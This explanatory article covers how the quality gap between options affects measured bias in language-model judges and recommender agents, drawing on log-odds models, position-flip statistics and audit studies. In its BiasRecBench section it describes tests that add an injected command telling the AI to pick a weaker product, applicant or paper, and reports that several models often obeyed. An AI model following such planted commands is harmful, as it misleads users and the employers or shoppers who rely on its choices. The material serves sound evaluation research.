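# Controlling the quality gap between options when measuring bias in AI judgments

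## What is a quality gap, and what can accuracy scores miss?

Researchers use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide which of two answers is better. Shopping agents use them to pick products, and recruiters use them to rank applicants. Irrelevant features can sway these choices, such as the order of the options, their length, or a famous name attached to one of them. How often this happens depends heavily on the quality gap, which is how much better the best option is than the next-best one. An evaluator who ignores this gap can easily conclude that a model is unbiased when the best option was just easy to identify.

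A job might require a suitable degree, relevant experience and certain skills. One applicant meets all three requirements, while another has the degree and the skills but too little experience. A model that reads both résumés should pick the first applicant, and usually does. To test for bias, a researcher can add a line to the weaker résumé saying that a chief executive highly recommends this person. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, ran this kind of test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o picked the best applicant 85 per cent of the time without the endorsement and 73.5 per cent with it. When the best applicant led by two requirements instead of one, the endorsement made no visible difference (98.5 per cent without it, 99 with it).

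It would be a mistake to conclude that the endorsement had lost its influence in the second case. It may have counted for just as much in the weaker applicant's favour, but there was now more on the other side for it to outweigh. (One could object that a chief executive's recommendation is real evidence about an applicant. Here the experimenters made it up, and it was not among the job's requirements, so a model that follows the requirements should ignore it.)

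A judge is a language model that scores pieces of work or chooses between them. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual formats: a score, a yes-or-no answer, a comparison of two items, or a selection from several. "Choosing model" is a wider term that also covers agents selecting products, papers or people. A cue is a feature, such as the endorsement above, that the experimenter adds or varies and that should not change the choice.

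Any quality gap needs a stated measure, and studies use different ones. Tang and colleagues measured job applicants by the number of requirements they met and academic papers by reviewers' scores, comparing an accepted paper that scored above 7 with borderline rejections that scored between 5 and 6. A gap of one requirement may not be equivalent to a gap of one reviewer point. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, instead derived the gap from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance between a system's win rate and the rate expected if every comparison were a tie. Because they counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which moves the win rate towards that expected rate, a judge that often contradicts itself will tend to produce small gaps regardless of the answers' quality.

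### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of choices in which the model picks the option designated as best. Comparing accuracy before and after a cue gives only the net change. When Tang and colleagues added the endorsement for Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, its accuracy fell only from 71.3 to 68 per cent. But its robustness rate, the share of choices that stay the same after a cue is added, was 74.7 per cent, so about a quarter of its choices had changed. Most of the changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong applicant with another. Some were probably random, since the researchers ran the models at a setting that lets the output vary from run to run.

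Accuracy can also rise because of bias. In the same recruitment task, another cue was a remark that the weaker applicant already had an offer from a well-known company. Accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points in all four large models tested. Tang and colleagues took this to mean that the cue had failed to deceive the models. But if a rival offer is irrelevant, a model that marks the weaker applicant down for having one is also biased, and this bias raises its accuracy score. The smaller rises may be due to chance, since 4 points is only eight cases out of 200.

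### Why a model picks the weaker option

A model that picks the weaker option may have failed to detect that the other was better. It may have detected the difference but chosen the weaker one on that run because its output is partly random. Or a cue may have systematically biased it towards the weaker option. These causes need different remedies. Asking the question several times and taking the majority verdict helps against random variation, but does not correct a bias that recurs every time.

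Repeating an identical question shows how much of a judge's inconsistency is random, and reversing the order of the options shows how much comes from position. A change of verdict when the order is reversed is called a position flip. A judge that gives stable verdicts on repeated questions can still be wrong because of position bias. Shi and colleagues ran both tests and found that, on one set of questions, GPT-4o gave the same verdict on almost every repetition but kept its verdict in only 76 per cent of cases when the order changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest repeatability of the judges in the study (0.992) and was also among the most position-biased.

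*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) also calculates how many flips randomness alone can produce. Suppose a judge prefers one of two answers for its content and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. Its verdict flips when it picks different answers in the two orders, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest when p is one half, where it equals 50 per cent, so a flip rate clearly above 50 per cent needs some effect of order. The paper's Gemma 2 judge flipped on 78.8 per cent of pairs, far above this limit. Its Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 judges flipped on 47.3 and 42.1 per cent, which could come from randomness, a mild position bias or some of each.

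Failure to detect a difference is the hardest of these causes to separate from a pull. A judge that finds two answers equally good must still pick one if it can't declare a tie. If it always picks the first, its verdict will flip every time the order is swapped, even though it uses position only to break ties. This is a reason for caution about the flip rates in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), which range from 24 to 53 per cent across four judges when the judges had to choose. A judge at 53 per cent might follow position even when the other answer is better, or only when it detects no difference in quality, and distinguishing these cases requires knowing how far apart the answers were in quality.

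### Log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing these influences. Rises from 50 to 59 per cent and from 90 to 99 per cent are both nine points, but the first removes less than a fifth of the errors and the second removes nine-tenths. Statisticians therefore often work with odds, the probability p of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite, and with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

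| Chance of picking the better option | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Zero means that the model is indifferent. A negative value means that it leans towards the weaker option.

This scale can express the quality gap as it affects the model's choices, which may not match the evaluator's count of requirements. The latent margin is the log-odds of choosing the better option when no cue is present. GPT-4o's 85 per cent in the recruitment test corresponds to a margin of about 1.73, and its 98.5 per cent to about 4.18. The bias shift is the amount by which a cue moves the log-odds. At the narrower gap, the endorsement lowered GPT-4o's log-odds from 1.73 to 1.02, a shift of about 0.7. These figures are rough because each comes from an average over many lists of applicants, some harder than others.

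The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, extends the idea to any number of options. It gives each option a single number, its strength, and makes the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal to the difference between their strengths. Suppose a judge prefers applicant A to applicant B 80 per cent of the time, and B to applicant C 70 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.85. Only differences matter, so C's strength can be set at 0, which puts B at 0.85 and A at about 2.23. The model then predicts that the judge will prefer A to C with log-odds of 2.23, or about 90 per cent of the time, even if nobody has run that comparison. If the real figure were 60 per cent, one number per applicant would not be enough to describe the judge's preferences.

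Evaluators estimate the strengths that best fit a record of wins and losses. Awuni and colleagues did this for answers written by four families of models. The strongest family scored 0.190 and the weakest −0.182. With that difference of 0.372, an answer from the strongest family would beat one from the weakest only about 59 per cent of the time. This is an average over many prompts, and on any single prompt one answer may be far better than the other.

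### How evaluators first measured bias

Before anyone controlled the gap, the usual method was to change something irrelevant and count the verdicts that changed with it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is their set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, showed the two answers to a judge in both orders, and checked whether the verdict held. It held in 65 per cent of cases with GPT-4 as the judge, 46.2 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 23.8 per cent with Claude-v1. They also added a cue to 23 answers that contained a numbered list, padding each answer with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with only 8.7 per cent for GPT-4.

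In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated the adding of cues for twelve kinds of bias. For many of them, a second language model rewrites one of the answers, for instance by inserting an invented citation. Other cues go into the instructions, such as a claim that 90 per cent of people prefer a particular answer. The judge then gives its verdict again, and the robustness rate records how often it stays the same. Ye and colleagues also repeated the question with nothing changed, to get a baseline for random variation. On their set of answers drawn from human-preference data, GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict 85.6 per cent of the time when the question was simply repeated, 84.6 per cent with a fake citation added and 63.8 per cent with the claim about majority opinion. Without the baseline, the fake citation would seem to have changed about 15 per cent of verdicts, when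 nearly all of those changes were probably random.

Even with a baseline, a single rate for a whole set of items depends on its mix of easy and hard choices. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) used GPT-4 to compare answers from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, with answers from two other systems, on 80 questions each. Against Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5 per cent of the time in either position, and GPT-4's verdict flipped on 5 per cent of the questions when the answers swapped places. Against ChatGPT, a much closer match, it flipped on 46.3 per cent. Pooling the two sets gives a flip rate of about 26 per cent for the same judge. The rate would be about 9 per cent with nine easy pairs for every close one, and about 42 per cent with the proportions reversed.

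Zheng and colleagues also report, in an appendix, that GPT-4's verdicts were more consistent when the quality gap was larger. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 kept the same verdict 67.5 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, and 98.8 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a related finding by Brocai and Becker that disagreement in text ranking is concentrated in pairs with small quality gaps. Easy items are also fairly common. Shi and colleagues had 15 judges assess MT-Bench answers, and on more than half of the items, over 80 per cent of the judges agreed.

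Flip rates from different studies are comparable only if the items are. GPT-4's 35 per cent flip rate in 2023 came from pairs of nearly identical answers, so comparing it with the 24 to 53 per cent reported in 2026 does not show whether judges have improved. Keeping the items fixed only partly solves the problem, because a more capable model detects differences that an older one missed. The same test is then easier, and the flip rate can fall even if position bias is just as strong. When nearly every choice is correct, the test can no longer detect a bias, which is called a ceiling effect.

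Ye and colleagues thought bias was worse on their human-preference data than on factual questions, and suggested this was because the factual answers differed more clearly in quality. That is plausible, but their design cannot confirm it because they used different cues on the two datasets. Emotional rewording, which they tried only on the factual questions, changed more verdicts in five of the six judges than fake citations did on the human-preference pairs, which were supposedly closer in quality. To separate the strength of a cue from the closeness of the options, a test needs to keep the cue the same and change only the quality gap.

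## Why does the same bias cause more errors when the options are close?

The same cue can easily decide a close choice but rarely changes the outcome when an AI is almost certain to pick the better option. An additive model makes this precise by adding the quality difference and the cue as separate amounts of log-odds.

### The additive model

With no cue present, the log-odds of choosing the better option are the latent margin, m. The logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds back into a probability, so accuracy is s(m). A cue on the weaker option with a bias shift of b lowers the log-odds to m − b, and accuracy to s(m − b). For a cue with b = 1, the results are:

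| Latent margin m | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue on weaker option | Fall in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 | 2.6 |

In every row, the cue divides the odds of a correct choice by the same number, e^b (about 2.7). At a margin of 1, this reduces the odds from 2.7 to 1 to even. At a margin of 4, it reduces them from about 55 to 1 to 20 to 1, so the judge still nearly always chooses the better option.

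The cue adds more percentage points of error when the options are close, but it multiplies the error rate by more when they are further apart, by 2.6 at a margin of 4 compared with 1.9 at a margin of 1. The bottom row can therefore be described as showing that the cue raised the error rate by three percentage points or that it more than doubled it.

The fall in accuracy is largest at a margin of b/2, not at zero. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, and the cue shifts the model along it from m to m − b. Accuracy falls most when that interval is centred on zero, which happens at m = b/2. For a weak cue, the fall is nearly the same at both margins, but with b = 3 it is 63.5 percentage points at a margin of 1.5 and only 45.3 at zero. At a margin of zero, the model already picks the weaker option half the time without the cue, so its accuracy can fall by at most 50 points.

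Evaluators already use models of this form. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model with one term for position and another for a judge's affinity for particular systems, all added together inside the logistic function. Real AI judges may not behave this way, and the most doubtful assumption is that b stays the same at every gap.

### What ceilings and averages hide

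A ceiling effect makes the bias much harder to detect when the gap is wide. At a margin of 1, an evaluator needs about 66 choices with the cue and 66 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in the table at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At a margin of 4, the evaluator needs about 570 of each. This may be why the chief executive's endorsement seemed to have no effect on GPT-4o when Tang and colleagues widened the gap to two job requirements. Even at full strength, the bias would have caused about three extra errors in 200 choices.

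Checks for position bias can fail in the same way. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of judges whose verdicts change between identical runs, found no position bias when it swapped the order of answers from two systems in different tiers. The paper lists as a limitation that a steady preference for the better system could have masked a position effect. Verdicts changed most often between runs on near-tied pairs, but the study did not run a full swap test on those pairs.

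Balanced designs can hide a bias even when the options are close. If the cue is on the better option half the time and on the weaker one the other half, pooled accuracy is the average of s(m + b) and s(m − b). With a margin of m = 1 and a bias of b = 1, the cue lowers pooled accuracy from 73.1 to 69.0 per cent, the average of 88.1 and 50.0. This is a fall of four points, although moving the cue from the better option to the weaker one lowers accuracy by 38. At a margin of zero, the cue does not change pooled accuracy, but moving it from one option to the other shifts the choice rate by 46 points. The cue can even raise pooled accuracy if the latent margin is negative, which happens when the model weighs quality differently from the evaluator and favours the "wrong" option. At m = −1, accuracy rises from 26.9 to 31.0 per cent. Reporting accuracy separately for each placement of the cue avoids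 the problem.

Mixing easy and hard items also distorts the measured shift. If half the items in a test have a margin of 0 and half have a margin of 4, putting a cue with b = 1 on the weaker option every time lowers average accuracy from 74.1 to 61.1 per cent. Converting those averages to log-odds gives a shift of 0.6, although the true shift is 1 on every item. The shift of about 0.7 calculated earlier for GPT-4o came from averages of this kind, so it is probably too low.

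### When does a verdict flip?

Position suits the additive model because swapping the options moves the cue from one to the other. Let b now be the log-odds that an option gains by coming first. The better option has log-odds of m + b when it comes first and m − b when it comes second.

A judge with no randomness always picks the option the total favours. If the margin m and the position shift b are both positive, the better option always wins when it comes first, but when it comes second it wins only if m is larger than b. Swapping the order therefore changes the verdict only when the margin is smaller than the position shift.

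*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) tested this on pairs of academic papers. Verdicts were more consistent across the two orders when reviewers' scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak. Reviewers' scores are only a rough guide to how a language model judges two papers, which would weaken the relationship. The study also chose pairs with substantial quality differences to limit position bias, which may have left few close pairs to compare.

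Adding randomness makes flips possible at any margin. If p₁ is the chance of picking the better option when it comes first and p₂ the chance when it comes second, the flip rate over independent runs is p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Substituting s(m + b) and s(m − b) and simplifying gives

flip rate = cosh b / (cosh b + cosh m)

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). It equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions.

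| Latent margin m | Flip rate with no position bias | Flip rate with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 5.3% |

The noiseless rule still partly holds, because a flip is more likely than not only when the position shift exceeds the margin. At a margin of 2, randomness alone accounts for 21 of the 29 points.

The formula also gives a lower limit on some judges' bias. Awuni and colleagues calculate that a judge that picks the first answer with probability q, regardless of content, flips with probability q² + (1 − q)². Their Gemma 2 judge flipped on 78.8 per cent of pairs, which implies a q of about 0.88, or a position shift of about 2. Their Yi 1.5 judge flipped on 53.4 per cent, which implies a q of about 0.63 and a shift of about 0.5. These are minimum values because flips are most common at a margin of zero. If Gemma 2 did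 have preferences between the answers, its position shift must have been larger to produce the same flip rate.

Flips are less informative about correctness than they might seem. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts, with the answers in their original order, with the reference verdicts in the JudgeBench benchmark. The judges agreed with the reference on 60 to 69 per cent of the pairs that did not flip, but only 47 to 51 per cent of those that did. A figure near 50 per cent for flipped pairs is close to inevitable, because one order gives the right answer and the other the wrong one, so accuracy over both orders is exactly half. The figure for stable pairs is more interesting because it means that 31 to 40 per cent of the stable verdicts were wrong.

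Running both orders also lets an evaluator separate the judge's preference, m, from its position bias, b. If L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of choosing a given answer when it comes first and second, then m = (L₁ + L₂)/2 and b = (L₁ − L₂)/2. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove an equivalent result in *BayesJudge* and point out that a single order gives only the sum of m and b. In practice, judges usually return a verdict rather than a probability, so estimating m and b requires many swapped pairs.

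Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, made a similar split using verdicts on a five-step scale, from a strong win for one answer (+2) to a strong win for the other (−2). On average, position moved the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B by 0.33 towards the second answer, and those of Nemotron-3-Nano by 0.89 towards the first. When the judges compared an answer with an exact copy of it, DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie in 95.8 and 99.6 per cent of cases. Nemotron did so in only 42.3 per cent and again leaned towards the first answer.

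That result is hard to explain with a constant shift, which should show up most clearly between identical options. DeepSeek and Qwen may have recognised the duplicates and treated them as a special case. Zheng and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that judges that always declared a tie between identical answers were strongly position-biased when the answers were merely similar. A lack of measured bias on identical texts is therefore poor evidence that a judge has no position bias.

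### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century, separates ability from bias in the same way. It describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the evidence distinguishes a signal from its absence. The criterion, c, is where the observer puts the threshold. Both come from the hit rate H (the share of real signals reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of non-signals reported):

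d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report a signal.

A pilot experiment by Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that a model can have useful evidence and still apply an extreme criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 had to say whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. It labelled at most 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI with every version of the prompt. Yet its confidence ratings would rank a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human one between 69 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt.

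In a two-way choice, the "signal" can be that the first option is better. The hit rate H, at which the model picks the first option when it is better, is then s(m + b). The false-alarm rate F, at which the model picks the first option when the second is better, is s(b − m). In log-odds, H and F differ by 2m and average b, so sensitivity corresponds to the latent margin and the criterion to the position shift with its sign reversed. At a margin of 1, a position shift of 1 raises H from 73.1 to 88.1 per cent and F from 26.9 to 50 per cent. The criterion moves from 0 to −0.59, while d′ barely changes, from 1.23 to 1.18. That small change occurs only because z assumes a normal curve, not a logistic one. The same calculation works for any other cue, with "the option carrying the cue" in place of "the first option".

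When a test includes many sizes of gap, sensitivity and criterion are features of the psychometric function, the curve that gives the probability of choosing the stronger option at each gap. If the log-odds of that choice rise by a for each unit of quality gap g, the margin is m = ag, and the slope a measures sensitivity. A cue on the weaker option lowers the log-odds by b, to ag − b, so the curve crosses 50 per cent at a gap of b/a. A model that is twice as sensitive therefore needs half the gap to overcome the same bias shift.

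*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves like this to 44 open models. The models had to say whether it would be wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. In several model families, the crossing point was closer to zero in larger models, and Dong and colleagues attribute part of this to higher sensitivity.

One finding suggests that a wider gap doesn't always mean a wider margin. The models' answers depended on whether the tool would help, and hardly at all on how much. No model said yes reliably more often when the tool brought a three-step improvement than when it brought a one-step improvement, and a simple step function predicted the answers as well as a logistic curve. If judges assessed quality like this, meeting extra criteria would not protect the better option from a cue. This can't be true of every task, because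 GPT-4o's accuracy on job applicants did rise with a second requirement. The tool questions also described how bad a situation was only with words such as "slightly" and "dangerously", so the models had little information about the size of the improvement.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, complicates comparisons between studies. It divides the log-odds between two fixed answers, so doubling it halves both m and b. Bias shifts measured at different temperatures are not directly comparable, although the ratio b/m is. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, expected temperature to move only the criterion when three small models answered factual questions, and found that it changed sensitivity as well. (In that experiment it also changed which answers the models gave.)

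Cacioli's multiple-choice results show the ceiling effect when accuracy is compared with d′, a measure of sensitivity. Three models scored 80.4, 94.5 and 97.5 per cent, with d′ values of 1.91, 2.85 and 3.31. Each percentage point between the top two models corresponds to more than twice as large a difference in d′ as each point between the bottom two.

### Would other explanations predict the same pattern?

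The additive model can explain why a cue causes more errors when the options are close, but so can a model in which the cue only breaks ties. Suppose an AI judge detects no difference between the options in a share u of choices and is right in all the others. Without a cue, it guesses in those choices, so its error rate is u/2. If a tie-breaking cue favors the weaker option, the judge gets all of those choices wrong and its error rate doubles to u. If some errors have other causes, the error rate less than doubles. So a cue that more than doubles the error rate must also change some choices in which the judge does detect a difference.

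GPT-4o's errors in the recruitment test rose from 15 to 26.5 per cent, a factor of 1.8. A bias that only breaks ties could produce that increase if the ties were between two applicants. Strong cues at wide gaps would be a better test, because with b = 2 and m = 4 the additive model predicts that errors rise more than sixfold, from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent. Letting the judge declare ties also helps. Zhang and colleagues prove that when judges must pick a side, the same data are compatible with any number of hidden ties.

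A lapse is an error unrelated to the size of the quality gap between the options. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes the usual way to include lapses, letting the curve level off before it reaches 0 or 100 per cent. A biased lapse would be a choice in which the model follows the cue and ignores quality. If this happens in a fixed share k of choices, accuracy falls from s(m) to (1 − k)s(m). The loss is now larger at wide gaps, where the model would otherwise choose correctly more often. But the share might not be fixed. In the paper's model of costly attention, one of the lapse rates falls from 20.8 to 0.9 per cent as the incentive to be accurate rises.

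The model might instead compare the options one attribute at a time and stop at the first difference. If it checks endorsements first, the endorsed applicant wins however large the gap in qualifications. If it checks degrees, then endorsements, then experience, an endorsement outweighs any lead in experience but never a lead in degrees. The endorsement's effect would then depend on which requirement the weaker applicant lacks, not on how many. If the model adds up the attributes, only the total margin matters, so two kinds of gap that produce the same accuracy without the endorsement should produce the same drop in accuracy with it.

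These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, that each explanation predicts when the cue is on the weaker option:

| Accuracy without cue | Additive, b = 1 | Tie-breaker | Lapses in 20% of choices | Cue consulted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 23.1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 73.1% | 23.1 | 26.9 | 14.6 | 73.1 |
| 88.1% | 15.0 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 88.1 |
| 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.8 | 19.6 | 98.2 |

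The additive and tie-breaker columns are similar from 73 per cent upwards, so a test with a few moderate gaps could not easily distinguish them. They differ most when the options are equal, where a pure tie-breaker would decide every choice. Lapses are easiest to recognise at very wide gaps, because their damage persists there while the damage from an additive cue eventually disappears. The contrast is even clearer in log-odds, where an additive shift stays constant as the gap widens, a tie-breaker's shift shrinks towards 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), and the shift from lapses keeps growing.

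### The same problem in audits of employers

Economists ran into this problem when they tested employers for discrimination. In an audit, researchers send employers pairs of applicants who have matching qualifications but differ in, for example, race, and compare how often each group gets the job. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that the result can depend on how well qualified the researchers make both applicants.

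Part of the reason, as already described, is that a fixed penalty changes more decisions when applicants are close to the threshold. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose perceived productivity exceeds a threshold, perceptions vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the employer deducts half a unit from Black applicants. This penalty lowers the hiring rate from 50 to 31 per cent for Black applicants whose qualifications put them exactly at the threshold, but only from 98 to 93 per cent for those two units above it.

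Heckman and Siegelman's critique goes further and shows that an audit can find discrimination where there is no penalty. Employers can't observe everything about an applicant, and they may believe that the unobserved part varies more in one group than in another. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) gives an example in which the unobserved part has the same average in both groups, but a variance of 2.25 in one and 1 in the other. If the matched applicants are one unit below the hiring threshold, the more variable group is hired 25 per cent of the time and the other group 16 per cent, because only someone with exceptional unobserved qualities can make up the shortfall. If they are one unit above it, the more variable group is hired less often, 75 per cent of the time compared with 84 per cent. Heckman noted that audits rarely reported where their applicants stood relative to the threshold.

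Heckman also thought that audits in Chicago, Washington and Denver showed little discrimination, and pointed out that employers in Chicago and Denver had treated about 86 per cent of pairs alike. But equal treatment is weak evidence of fairness when employers reject most applicants. In 74.6 per cent of the Chicago pairs neither applicant got a job, so we can't tell from those pairs whether employers had a preference. In 28 of the Chicago pairs only one applicant got the job, and 19 of those 28 were white.

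*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) showed that the remedy is to vary the applicants' quality. If better qualifications raise perceived productivity equally in both groups but raise the hiring rate less in one, the unobserved part of productivity must vary more in that group. Estimating this difference makes it possible to isolate the penalty. The same reasoning applies to models that choose between options. If a cue causes a ten-point drop in one model and a five-point drop in another, both tested at a single quality gap, the cue may have a stronger effect on the first model, or the two models may just have different margins.

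Neumark applied the method to an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had sent employers fictitious résumés with typically Black or white names. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names. A standard analysis found that a Black name lowered the callback rate by about 3 percentage points. Neumark's method estimated the penalty itself at 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the specification, and suggested that a difference in variability partly masked it. That difference was not statistically significant in any specification, so the data are also compatible with no masking. The method also assumes that qualifications matter equally for both groups. If employers gave less credit to Black applicants' qualifications, the callback rates could look much the same.

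## What happens to measured bias when the quality gap is narrowed?

Neumark could isolate the penalty because the résumés in the experiment differed in quality. Early studies of AI judges relied on similar variation, using large sets of existing verdicts to check whether bias was worse when the options were close in quality. Shi and colleagues had 15 judges compare answers from dozens of systems with those of a fixed opponent. When the order of the answers changed, the judges kept the same verdict most often for systems that beat the opponent nearly always or hardly ever, and least often for systems that won about half the time. Every judge showed this pattern, though many individual systems were exceptions.

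Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because a contradictory pair of verdicts counted as half a win for each side. If a judge keeps its verdict in a share c of the pairs, a system's win rate must lie between (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2, so the quality gap (the distance from one half) can't exceed c/2. A gap of 0.4 is therefore only possible if the judge was consistent in at least 80 per cent of pairs. Small gaps are more informative, because two systems could each win half the questions without the judge ever contradicting itself. The direction of the flips is also informative. On MT-Bench, Claude and Gemini Pro models leaned more towards one position as the gap narrowed, whereas the GPT models' flips stayed fairly evenly split between the first and second positions.

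Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, studied a case where the quality gap seems to be fixed and as wide as possible. Two models each answered a mathematics problem, one correctly and one incorrectly, and a judge had to say whether both, neither or only one of them was right. The judges' accuracy still ranged from below 20 per cent to almost 100, depending on which models had written the answers. The judges nearly always recognised the correct answer when it came from the model that was much better at mathematics in general, but often failed to when it came from the weaker model.

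Stephan and colleagues infer that judges are biased towards better models, perhaps because those models write more convincingly. They could predict 70 to 75 per cent of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. But if a strong model gets a problem wrong and a weak one gets it right, the problem is probably misleading, and the judge may have made the same mistake as the strong model. On either explanation, the measured gap was constant (one right answer, one wrong) while the latent margin varied from strongly positive to strongly negative. An evaluator who narrows the measured gap therefore has to check that the latent margin narrows too.

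### How BiasRecBench sets the gap

Tang and colleagues set the gap in advance. Their benchmark, BiasRecBench (March 2026), is the source of the recruitment test with the chief executive's endorsement. A typical choice has five options, and each option has a score S, usually the number of criteria it meets. Every weaker option must satisfy

0 < S(best) − S(weaker) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest lead allowed. The lower bound ensures that there is a right answer, and the upper bound keeps the choice hard enough for a cue to matter.

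For job applicants, the criteria are the three requirements in the earlier example, and each weaker applicant misses one, so ε is 1. For products, the criteria are the requirements in a shopper's search, such as brand, material and colour, and each weaker product misses exactly one. Papers fit the formula less neatly. Reviewers scored the best paper above 7 and its rivals between 5 and 6, so its lead is always more than a point and has no stated maximum. Each domain has 200 choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the weaker options, and Tang and colleagues kept it out of the tests.

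To add a cue, they pick one weaker option and either attach a fixed phrase or have Claude rewrite the text. Four kinds of cue appear in all three domains: a change of position, padding, an irrelevant remark (such as a paper's author promising to help save polar bears) and an injected command telling the AI system to choose that option. Other cues are specific to a domain, such as a boast about a famous laboratory in a paper or a claim that a product is a best-seller.

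The table shows some of the results, as accuracy in per cent without and with the cue.

| Cue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious link, papers | 92.5 → 60.0 | 95.0 → 57.0 | 94.0 → 84.0 | 85.0 → 68.0 |
| Popularity, products | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
| Endorsement, applicants | 64.5 → 44.0 | 83.5 → 41.5 | 82.0 → 73.5 | 80.0 → 74.5 |
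| Injected command, products | 86.5 → 40.5 | 92.5 → 97.0 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 88.0 |
| Injected command, applicants | 64.5 → 25.5 | 67.5 → 94.5 | 82.0 → 61.5 | 80.0 → 55.0 |

(The paper's prose misstates a few of these. It gives Gemini 3 Pro's loss from the prestigious link as 32.5 points, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure. Gemini 3 Pro lost 38.)

Gemini 3 Pro lost the most accuracy in each of the first three rows, but its accuracy rose when a weaker product or applicant came with an injected command. It may have treated the command as a sign of manipulation and rated the option lower, which would be sensible. On papers, though, injected commands lowered its accuracy from 93 to 79 per cent, the largest fall among the four models.

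The accuracy figures without a cue are a bigger problem. Apart from chance variation, they should be the same in every test of one model in one domain, but Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 56.5 to 91 per cent on job applicants. In log-odds, the margin was about 0.3 in the lowest test and 2.3 in the highest, although the best applicant led by one requirement each time. Because the margins differ so much, the size of the fall in accuracy is a poor guide to which cue has the strongest effect.

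Some of the labels are also debatable. In the example Tang and colleagues print, a shopper searches for a deep frying pan in stainless steel. The "best" product is a 12-inch stainless steel pan, and the "weaker" one is sold as a stainless steel deep frying pan. DeepSeek-R1 described both as excellent and picked the first. After the researchers added best-seller badges to the second, it switched, citing both the badges and the pan's suitability for deep frying. The badges probably caused the switch, but it's hard to call the new choice a clear error.

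### One requirement or two?

Tang and colleagues then widened the gap, but only for GPT-4o in recruitment. They gave it lists in which the weaker applicants met only one of the three requirements, and repeated the tests with all seven recruitment cues. Injected commands cut its accuracy from 85.0 to 61.5 per cent when the lead was one requirement, but left it at 99.0 per cent when the lead was two. Tang and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning hides a model's biases when the options differ sharply.

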